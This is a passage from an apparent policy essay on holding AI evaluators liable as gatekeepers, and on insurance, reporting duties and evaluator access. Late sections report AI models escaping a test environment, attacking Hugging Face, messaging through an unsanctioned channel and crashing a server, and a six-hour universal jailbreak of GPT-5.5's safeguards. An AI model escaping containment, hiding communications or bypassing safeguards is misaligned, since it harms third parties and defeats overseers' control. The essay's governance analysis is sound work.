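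Proponents reply that legislators can change how auditors are selected, paid and supervised. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tried to do this after Enron, with mixed results. Auditors still depend on their clients for income, and Brundage and colleagues report that inspectors from the Act's oversight board have repeatedly found auditors working laxly and following procedures in ways that can miss larger problems.

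Brundage and colleagues would go further for AI. A new oversight body could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation and have a second auditor repeat an audit. At the third level of assurance, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. The money might come from an industry levy, a regulator-run fund, business customers or insurers. They admit there is little evidence about which of these works best.

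Some rules from finance would be hard to apply to AI evaluators. Financial auditors often have to treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An evaluator whose only clients were six frontier developers, all paying the same amount, would get about 17% of its fees from each. It could stay under the limit by taking other work, or the limit could be higher for AI, but a levy would address the problem more directly.

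In later work, Coffee has argued that auditing reforms will achieve little unless they address agency costs, the losses that arise when managers pursue their own interests instead of the shareholders'. Coffee looks to activist and diversified shareholders for pressure. That remedy does not transfer well to AI. False accounts are likely to hurt shareholders, but the victims of a dangerous model may own no shares in the developer, whose shareholders could even gain from an early release. This is a reason to have a public body choose the evaluator, and it makes the freedom to choose and switch in Hadfield and Clark's scheme look like a serious weakness.

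### A required certificate that missed a fraud

The breast implant case raises a problem that better incentives alone would not solve. The original version of Clark and Hadfield's proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), listed private certification of medical devices among the precedents with more hopeful lessons. But TÜV Rheinland, whose certificate Poly Implant Prothèse needed, missed the fraud, and French health inspectors found it in 2010.

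TÜV could have refused the certificate, but it did not know it had a reason to. The German and French courts disagreed about whether it should have found out, but the EU's Court of Justice expected a certifier to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply.

The power to refuse approval does not by itself oblige a gatekeeper to investigate. EU lawmakers had to impose part of that duty separately, by making unannounced visits compulsory. A statute that gave AI evaluators a veto would also have to specify how thoroughly they must investigate before deciding whether to use it. It could let them accept a developer's own list of the models it has trained, as an auditor at the first level of assurance largely would, or require them to check the list against records of the company's computer use.

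## The view that liability should fall on someone else

Some writers would hold the developer liable rather than the evaluator. The developer built the model, profited from it and decided to release it, so they argue that it should pay when the model causes harm. Other proposals give the main role to an insurer or a regulator. Under most of these proposals, an evaluator would not be liable for a danger it honestly missed.

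Tuch gives a reason to consider these options first. Gatekeeper liability supplements the penalties on a company and the people who run it. Lawmakers can justify it only where the combination deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. Tuch thinks this is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to prove to policymakers wary of new liability. They would need proof, among other things, of Kraakman's first condition, that direct penalties do not deter.

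### Making the developer pay

Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration had embraced direct liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and that conflict was likely over who would pay. The AI critic Gary Marcus also wants developers to be liable, but in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) he objects to people who treat liability as an argument against regulation.

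The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, made the economic case for developer liability in its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to spend more on safety as the risk grows, without anyone having to update a rule. The developer also chooses the precautions, and it often knows better than a legislator which ones are cheapest.

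Lawyers disagree about how far current law already does this. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, developers are liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reads negligence law more broadly, as allowing a court to find that releasing a model was itself careless if nobody knew how to make it safe. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer, when sued over its model's dangerous behavior, argued that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The defendants argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

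### Harms that exceed the developer's assets

The main difficulty with direct liability, as with suing a small auditor, is that the defendant cannot pay more than it has. If a developer with assets A has a chance p of causing harm H, and H is larger than A, its expected loss is at most p × A.

In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in damage, and it can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns below add the cost of each regime to the expected loss, assuming the developer is strictly liable.

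| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A developer that cares only about money picks the basic regime, although the comprehensive one would be much the cheapest for society.

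Ramakrishnan uses the example to defend negligence, under which a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. This rule encourages more care only if the standard isn't too expensive to meet. If courts accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would adopt it, because it costs $50 million and the developer could otherwise expect to pay $60 million. If courts demanded the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, the developer would do better to stay with the basic regime and risk bankruptcy.

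Large technology companies could pay more than the developer in this example. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works at an AI insurance company, considered a bill of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each almost certainly pay it. Smaller developers plausibly could not. Trout counted Anthropic among them in 2025, but company finances have changed a great deal since. Ramakrishnan, however, is thinking of harms of a trillion dollars or more, which would bankrupt even the richest developers.

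Ramakrishnan adds that liability can make a developer more reckless once the developer has caused harm it cannot pay for. The developer may then gamble on a risky new model, because success could save it and failure would cost it little more than it already expects to lose.

Kraakman's first condition therefore seems to hold for catastrophes, but much less clearly for ordinary harms that a developer can pay for. Frontier evaluators mostly look for dangers that could lead to catastrophes. Like developers, they could not pay for a catastrophe, but under Kraakman's theory they would not need to. A gatekeeper usually gains little from letting misconduct through, so a modest penalty can outweigh that gain and lead it to refuse. This prevents the misconduct only if the developer cannot go ahead without the gatekeeper.

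### How lawsuits can discourage testing

Ramakrishnan also objects to relying on direct liability because it can discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. If a company tests a model and finds a risk, victims can later use its records to help prove that the model caused their injuries. The records can also show that the company knew of the risk, which may lead a court to award punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that never ran the test has no such records. Makers of chemicals and cars have the same incentive to avoid testing, but regulators can order them to test their products and report the results. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for frontier AI, where society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks.

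Liability also gives a developer some reason to choose the riskier form of release, which is to let anyone download the model. If criminals attack a hospital with a downloaded model, the hospital may never be able to prove which model they used. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, there are records of its use.

Testing records can also help a developer in court. In one suit over a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI cites "thorough safety testing" and says the model passed. Its defense would have been weaker if it had done no testing. The net effect of liability on testing is uncertain, and it may depend on whether the company expects a test to rule out a danger or fears the test will confirm it.

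Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer pay extra damages if it harms someone without having hired competent, credibly independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable for the same failure. Developers would then have a financial reason to hire evaluators, who would owe nothing themselves. Ramakrishnan doubts that even this would be enough, and concludes that outside experts or officials need legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs. This is a change from 2024, when Ramakrishnan argued in *The Wall Street Journal* for building on tort law because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared.

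### Whether evaluators already have reason to be strict

Kraakman's second condition is that private incentives are inadequate. As the earlier discussion of METR showed, an evaluator with no fees to lose may still want to stay on good terms with developers. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that leading testing organizations across the field depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, and that former employees of the developers founded many of them. Ramakrishnan adds that it is reasonable to suppose many of these former employees still hold shares or options in their old companies.

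The evaluators have tried to deal with this themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organizations, has called on frontier companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) disputes that the members meet that description, citing shared funders, overlapping boards and staff who have moved between evaluators, charities and AI companies.

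The forum also has a written standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) criticizes the standard for not covering recent employment, past consulting, or pending job offers. The standard also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it cannot address an evaluator's hope that a developer will invite it back. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under review and offers him a job at four times his salary while he is still writing the report.

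Ties like these show a motive for leniency, which is weaker evidence than a lenient report would be. The motive also has limits, because an evaluator that missed something obvious would lose credibility with governments, donors and other researchers. Even so, relying on reputation alone would be optimistic when the developer controls both access and future jobs, so the second condition is probably met.

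In Kraakman's scheme, that counts in favor of making evaluators liable, but a legislature could also address the cause. If someone other than the developer chose the evaluator and could require the developer to grant access, the developer's goodwill would matter much less.

### Compulsory insurance as a gate

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes giving the role of referee to insurers. Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, is responding to plans for licensed private regulators of the kind Hadfield and Clark described. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Weil expects developers to choose the most lenient ones.

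Under Weil's alternative, the law would require each frontier developer to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. Before selling a policy, an insurer would examine what the developer's models can do, how they performed in safety tests and how widely the developer planned to deploy them. It could employ its own specialists or hire an outside evaluator. The policy would cover all of the developer's operations for a year at a time. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer undertook a new frontier training run or decided to let people download a model. It could also require the developer to fix safety problems to keep its cover. The developer would remain liable for any harm it caused, and the insurer would pay up to the policy's limit.

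Weil borrows the idea from the history of product testing. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment was likely to start fires in the buildings they covered. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a safe one. But a company that rents an AI agent may care less about an attack the agent carries out on someone else.

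A developer can do without a voluntary evaluation, but not without an insurance policy if operating uninsured is illegal. An insurer, unlike a voluntary evaluator, also loses money when it is too lenient. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage that its policy covers. The insurer should expect to pay out an average of $100 million a year, so if it charges $60 million to win the business, it expects to lose $40 million. A developer refused by one insurer can try another, as it could with auditors, but the second insurer would face the same expected payout.

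A compulsory insurer thus comes closer to meeting Kraakman's third condition than any voluntary evaluator does. But it fully meets the condition only if the government is willing to stop uninsured developers and prevents developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout would ban such subsidiaries, known as pure captives.

Weil expects insurance premiums to matter more than outright refusal of coverage. An insurer that cannot tell how risky a system is will charge more, which gives the developer a reason to open its models to inspection. The evaluator would work for the insurer, which loses money if the assessment is wrong. The insurer could stop hiring an evaluator after a poor report, without a court having to decide what the evaluator owed the public.

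### Thin data, capped cover and cheap policies

Insurers normally estimate risk from past losses, but they have few AI losses to study and no catastrophes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers also lack basic facts about their clients, such as which models the clients run and whether their claimed safety controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good system for verifying clients' security.

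Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before there was any record of satellite failures, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. An insurer only needs a price at which it is willing to provide coverage, and it can set a high one where the evidence is poor.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) suggests getting better estimates of AI losses through an exercise like the one the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In 2026 the scenario combined a hijacked cargo plane exploding over data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers in the Treasury's terrorism insurance program must answer, and the whole program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. A similar exercise for AI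 would produce estimates of how large the losses could be, but insurers would still need to know how likely those losses are, and estimating that depends on the same immature science that evaluators use.

Limited cover is a more serious problem. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 800 times as much. If a developer had a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, an insurer with a $20 billion policy would expect to pay $200 million a year whether the disaster did $20 billion in damage or $16 trillion.

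Weil accepts this and says that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The proposal therefore also requires insurers to disclose their risk assessments, makes them liable for false ones, and adds public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. For the worst dangers, this brings back much of the original problem, since the law would again hold a private assessor with limited money liable for its judgment of catastrophic risk.

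There are several ideas for stretching the money further:

- Oxford Law Blogs (2025) carried a proposal to make frontier developers share the cost of one another's catastrophes, so that each would have a reason to watch the rest.
- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments, but could lose it if a defined AI disaster occurred.
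- The government could pay part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. US law also limits what the nuclear industry owes after an accident, but as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability*, a cap on payment does nothing to limit the damage.

Weil also argues that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as tighter security and closer monitoring of AI agents, are largely the same ones that prevent catastrophes. This is plausible for models that escape from a test environment, because small escapes can cause ordinary losses before a catastrophic one happens. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a model could produce no claims before it helped someone start an epidemic.

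Competition can also push prices too low. Like a lax private regulator, the insurer charging $60 million in the earlier example would probably go ten years without a claim, collecting $600 million. If it held only $2 billion and could avoid paying the rest of a claim by going bankrupt, its expected loss would be $20 million a year, and the policy would be profitable. Capital requirements for insurers can reduce this problem, but Trout notes that insurers in other industries have underpriced risk to gain customers and have encouraged clients to comply only superficially or hide information.

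Weil relies on competition to make prices accurate, whereas Trout would prefer a single specialized insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a customer-owned mutual. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual for frontier developers that would enforce safety standards and have members review one another's accidents. Members would not need to undercut rivals on price, and each would lose money if another were careless. But the developers would own the mutual that inspects them, and they might all prefer mild standards for risks too large for it to cover. A mutual might not make insurers much more independent of evaluators either, since Dattani sits on METR's board, as Bak-Coleman points out.

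### A duty to report instead of a duty to refuse

A gatekeeper could also help without blocking anything. In *Collaborative Gatekeepers* (2016), Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed requiring lawyers, banks and accountants to tell a regulator when they suspect a client of wrongdoing. They modeled the idea on the rules against money laundering. The gatekeeper would not also have to stop the client or withdraw.

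Tuch supports the proposal, with reservations. Because suspicion is enough to trigger the duty, gatekeepers find it harder to protect themselves by ignoring warning signs. They also have to act early, before a close relationship with the client makes them reluctant to. And a single regulator can combine reports from several gatekeepers who each have only part of the information.

The duty to warn the regulator would suit evaluators who cannot veto a release. A developer could ignore an evaluator's warning and release the model, but the regulator would already have the warning. Telling only the developer's safety committee would not achieve this, because the committee is part of the company under suspicion.

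A statute would still need to override confidentiality agreements, which once barred METR from telling outsiders what it had found. It would also need to guarantee evaluators access, because a developer could otherwise avoid reports by not inviting any evaluators. Finally, it would have to define what evaluators must report. Banks can report suspected fraud because fraud is already illegal, but a developer may be able to release a very dangerous model without breaking any law. A legislature might require a report when a model crosses a danger threshold in the developer's own policy, or when the developer has misdescribed its test results to the public.

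The regulator must also be able to act on what evaluators tell it. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a forum post, argues that evaluations are worth little unless regulations require action after a worrying result. A regulator would need the legal power to delay a release or order changes, and enough expert staff to judge ambiguous evidence quickly. Weil's complaint about licensed auditors applies too, since a government that cannot tell a good audit from a bad one may not know how to respond to an evaluator's suspicions.

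Gadinis and Mangels would add the duty to existing gatekeeper liability and give gatekeepers who report immunity from lawsuits over the information they provide, as long as they continue to act in good faith. Tuch worries that this immunity is hard to get right. For example, an underwriter might report an early suspicion about a company's accounts. If courts read the immunity narrowly, the underwriter still has to investigate, perhaps more thoroughly than before, because its report shows that it had seen warning signs. If courts read it broadly, the underwriter has much less reason to keep checking after reporting.

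Voluntary AI evaluators don't face the liability that underwriters face under securities law, so broad immunity would remove little of their current incentive to be careful. It could also protect them if a developer sued over a breach of confidence. But immunity would weaken that incentive if a legislature made evaluators liable as gatekeepers and also gave them the reporting duty. An evaluator could then report a vague worry on the first day, run a few superficial tests and claim immunity. Lawmakers could limit the immunity to the act of reporting, so that evaluators remained liable for failing to do testing they had promised.

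Tuch would extend the proposal by encouraging gatekeepers on the same transaction to share information with one another, since some wrongdoing looks suspicious only when they combine what they know. OpenAI's outside assessors are in a similar position. Apollo Research might see a few odd results that don't seem worth reporting until Transluce, which is reviewing OpenAI's own tests, finds that those tests would have missed them.

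## Whether a release depends on the evaluator's agreement

Langenbucher doubts that liability suits auditors whose clients can decline to use them, and Hadfield and Clark want the law to remove that option. All three assume that a developer can now release a model without an outside evaluator's agreement. The evidence supports this assumption for Anthropic and OpenAI. Their evaluators gained more access and more freedom to publish during 2026, but none of the published terms lets an evaluator block a release.

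An evaluator without a veto may still have some leverage because it can withhold things a developer wants. It can refuse to do the work, keep its name out of the developer's safety report, decline to give a favorable conclusion, or refuse to stay quiet about an unfavorable one. How much leverage it has depends on what the developer would lose and whether the developer could release the model anyway.

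### Refusing the work, the name or a good opinion

A developer loses information when an evaluator refuses to test its model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. Before releasing them, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous they could become if someone wanted help with biological or cyber attacks. Outside assessors reviewed the method over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the process in response. It also published which of the assessors' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

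OpenAI ran those experiments itself, partly because few organizations outside the major developers have the necessary equipment and skills. If the assessors had refused to take part, OpenAI would have had a less reliable estimate of the danger, but it could still have released the models.

OpenAI's policies would not have stopped it either. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit-controlled company, compares two of them. The older Preparedness Framework includes working with third parties on evaluations. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California and European rules, says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but that framework leaves outside testing to the company's discretion.

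An evaluator gains even less leverage by withholding its name from the safety report. Developers usually describe outside tests in a system card, a document they publish alongside a model. A card without any respected outside names would probably look less convincing, but the developer could fill it with its own results. The evaluator may also be unable to withdraw its findings. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 classify a tester's work product as confidential information and provide that OpenAI will in some cases license it back to the tester for research, which suggests that OpenAI sometimes owns the results. If a tester with such a contract objected to the use of its name, OpenAI might still use its findings.

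An evaluator can take the apparently more serious step of refusing to endorse the developer's safety argument, and METR did something close to this in 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey of how people used the model, and METR criticized the survey's size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

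But Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6. Evidence that emerged after the release, including METR's own tests, persuaded METR that the risk was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and the model stayed on sale.

With a veto, METR might have held back Opus 4.6 until Anthropic produced a convincing argument, delaying a model that METR later judged to pose very little risk of this kind. Supporters of a veto could reply that some of the reassuring evidence existed only because people were already using the model, and that releasing a more dangerous model to gather such evidence would be reckless.

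### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator can also threaten to publish a bad result if its contract allows it. Under the terms OpenAI disclosed in 2025, testers needed its written approval to publish. Outputs of unreleased models were confidential, so a tester could not warn the public about a model before its launch unless OpenAI agreed. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never made payment depend on a test's results.

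Developers offered outside evaluators more access in the autumn of 2026, after an incident at OpenAI. In July the company disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. In the pledge, which Gyges quotes, he compared them to bank supervisors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month.

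Under Anthropic's October arrangement with METR, six METR employees would work in the company's offices and publish their findings. Boero (2026) explained in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto their reports. However, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* that the company had kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

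The redactions are meant to be narrow, but they can remove a lot, as they did in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Anthropic said it was trying to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, then wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. METR's right to publish its conclusions therefore did not give Parliament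 the means to check them.

OpenAI's terms, announced in November, are more restrictive in some respects. OpenAI lets its four embedded assessors publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The details vary by assessor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

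Transluce can publish its conclusions, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about such models while they remain internal. If Transluce finds something alarming in one, it can still tell OpenAI.

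Delaying publication can be useful, because an evaluator that publishes a way around a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed the flaw may help criminals. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* therefore provides for warning developers in advance about serious security flaws, while preserving Transluce's freedom to publish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix findings before publication. But these delays apply to the evaluator's report, and the principles do not require OpenAI to hold back the model for the same period, so the public could start using it before reading about the flaw.

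### What publication can do without a veto

Publishing an evaluator's findings works by giving other people a reason to act. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic's research speed raised concern among AI researchers about how close companies are to having AI build its own successors, and that some people in the field called for new regulation. METR needed no power over Anthropic to prompt this reaction. But outside pressure builds slowly, and a developer can schedule a launch for the following week.

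Cotra argues that outside investigators should aim to publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry could form their own views, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. This is a good case for publication even if evaluators never get a veto. It may even be a reason to delay giving them one, because the scientific standards that would justify blocking a release do not yet exist.

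The prospect of an embarrassing report may also lead a developer to fix a problem privately, and outsiders might never learn that the evaluator played a part. The public record therefore probably understates evaluators' influence. But the developer could still resist that influence if a rival was about to launch a better model, which is when a veto would matter most.

### The committee that has delayed OpenAI's releases

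OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed models, but it is internal. It belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which appoints the company's directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that preserved the committee's role. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release.

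The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified about its work in *Musk v. Altman*, the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. It had also held up models many other times by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter reported no pushback from the company.

The testimony is good evidence that the committee can make OpenAI delay a release, but it does not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. An outside evaluator's findings may have prompted one of the requests for delay, but no public evidence establishes that.

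The committee differs from an outside tester mainly because its authority does not depend on the company inviting it in. It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and the company would have to answer to two attorneys general if it ignored that right. Transluce has six weeks of access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more. If Transluce objected to a release, OpenAI could proceed anyway.

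Kraakman's theory is about outsiders, but the committee is not much of one. In September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The restructuring agreements required OpenAI to name, within a year, a second director who served only the nonprofit, and it had not yet done so. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members work part-time, had its own staff. OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions, so the extent of the right of approval is uncertain.

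The months before the attack on Hugging Face show why staffing matters, because a right to stop a release is of little use to people who do not learn of the danger. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unsanctioned channel since May. In late June the company's responders connected suspicious activity to a test but advised that they did not need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server in July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about any of this in time to intervene.

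Outside evaluators could help with that. Transluce will give the committee its full, unredacted findings and can raise disagreements with it directly. An outsider's findings could therefore stop a release, but only if the committee reads the report in time and agrees with it. The arrangement is new, and Transluce's staff were not due to start work until December.

The arrangement also affects who should be liable. If a court asked who could have stopped a dangerous OpenAI release, the committee would be a much more plausible answer than Transluce. The committee's members are directors with their own duties, so the court would naturally ask whether they carried out those duties, and gatekeeper liability would add little.

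### Government testing of GPT-5.5

The UK's AI Security Institute, an expert tester, found a serious problem in its tests of GPT-5.5 but had no power to veto the model's release in April 2026. It tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and the safeguards against misuse. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes the results.

The institute found that GPT-5.5 was the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI nevertheless planned to offer a version to the general public, relying on safeguards that would block dangerous requests from ordinary users while letting vetted customers do more.

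After six hours of work, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that could get around those safeguards generally. OpenAI says it then fixed the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. The institute could not properly run the tests needed to verify the final version, and OpenAI released the model without the institute's confirmation.

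The institute's finding seems to have made the product safer, since OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. This is the clearest example here of a developer changing a release after an outside test. But the release did not depend on the institute's agreement. If the law had required its approval, OpenAI would have had to give the institute a version it could test properly and wait for the result. The wait might have been short, since the first search took six hours, although becoming confident that no jailbreak exists takes longer than finding one.

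Transformer acknowledges that the updated safeguards may have been robust, and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts. But it objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. Anthropic had meanwhile chosen to keep Mythos, a model with similar or slightly better hacking abilities, from general release. No outside evaluator could have blocked the release if Anthropic had decided to go ahead.

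Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack on it also contributed to a slowdown in OpenAI's training. OpenAI did not realize its models were responsible until Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. In August, OpenAI said it would adopt new safeguards and slow its training, citing both the attack and an early finding that Astra, the model it was preparing, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. The disclosure came after the harm, and Hugging Face had no say over when training resumed.

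These cases include changes to a testing method, a risk report, a set of safeguards and a training schedule. No developer in these cases canceled or postponed a release because an outside evaluator withheld its agreement.

### Whether the market could make a refusal costly

Evaluators might gain leverage without any change in the law. Investors could decline to fund a developer that lacked a good outside report, business customers could refuse to buy its models, and insurers could charge it more. The developer could still ignore an evaluator, but it would lose money by doing so. Securities analysts have some similar power over companies that want to sell shares.

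An evaluator's refusal to endorse a model is likely to delay its release only if the developer would lose more by releasing it without the endorsement than by waiting. Suppose a model will earn $100 million a month for the 12 months before a newer one replaces it, and an evaluator declines to endorse it because of a problem that would take two months to fix. Waiting would cost the developer $200 million. If customers who insist on an endorsement account for 10% of sales, releasing the model without one would cost $120 million, so the developer would go ahead. If they account for 25%, it would cost $300 million, so the developer would wait. In this example, the refusal delays the release only if those customers account for more than a sixth of sales.

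The share would have to be larger if the developer feared losing customers permanently to a competitor during the delay. It could be smaller if a bad report also frightened investors or led an insurer to withdraw cover. The type of customer also matters. A few large banks or government departments might insist on a report successfully, because each can negotiate its own contract, where millions of individual subscribers could not.

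Some evidence points to political and competitive demand for outside evaluation. Anthropic notes that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The British committee's letter shows that legislators read these reports and want to see what they are based on. Mowshowitz describes Altman's promise of employee-level access as a response to Anthropic's, which suggests that a developer may not want to look less open than its rival.

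This kind of competition did not make OpenAI keep its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, but it still started the program on its own terms.

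Evidence of commercial demand is weaker. Langenbucher only predicts that investors will start asking for outside checks, and Brundage and colleagues only recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI. The insurers Weil describes would have a strong interest in good evaluations, but only after a legislature made insurance compulsory. A large customer's contract that required a favorable report would be more convincing evidence, as would an insurer that charged a developer less for having one.

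Buyers would also have to care about what a report concludes. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assignment. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect this. A customer whose purchasing rules only required an independent assessment might accept an inconclusive report as readily as a reassuring one, in which case the developer would need an evaluator to participate but would not need its approval.

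Customers have the least influence over internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, because there is no sale for them to refuse. Much of the new evaluation work concerns this stage. OpenAI said its first embedded assessments would focus on models during training and internal use, and METR designed its review of four developers to be repeated periodically, independently of any public release. A large customer could refuse to buy a developer's public models until an evaluator had also approved the developer's internal practices. But the customer would be giving up a useful product to reduce a risk that falls mostly on other people, and few companies are likely to do that unless their competitors do the same.

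## Whether developers can skip the test or change testers

Kraakman argued that gatekeeper liability is effective only if gatekeepers can prevent misconduct whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. A developer that wants to avoid a particular evaluator may be able to release a model without any outside test, rely on its own tests, hire a different evaluator, or start using the model inside the company before an outsider has examined it. A law can prevent one of these and still allow the others, so its details matter more than whether it mentions independent review.

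### Four ways round an evaluator

Releasing a model with no outside test is the simplest way to avoid an outside evaluator, and the easiest for the public to notice. If a developer usually names outside evaluators in its system cards, readers may wonder why a new card lists none. They are less likely to ask this of a developer that has never used outside evaluators.

An in-house test is less conspicuous than no test because the developer still has results to publish. It may also be better than an outsider's test, since the developer's staff know the model and have more computing power. But no outsider chooses the tasks or can object if the company leaves out a bad score. A law that requires a risk assessment, but not an outside assessor, allows in-house testing.

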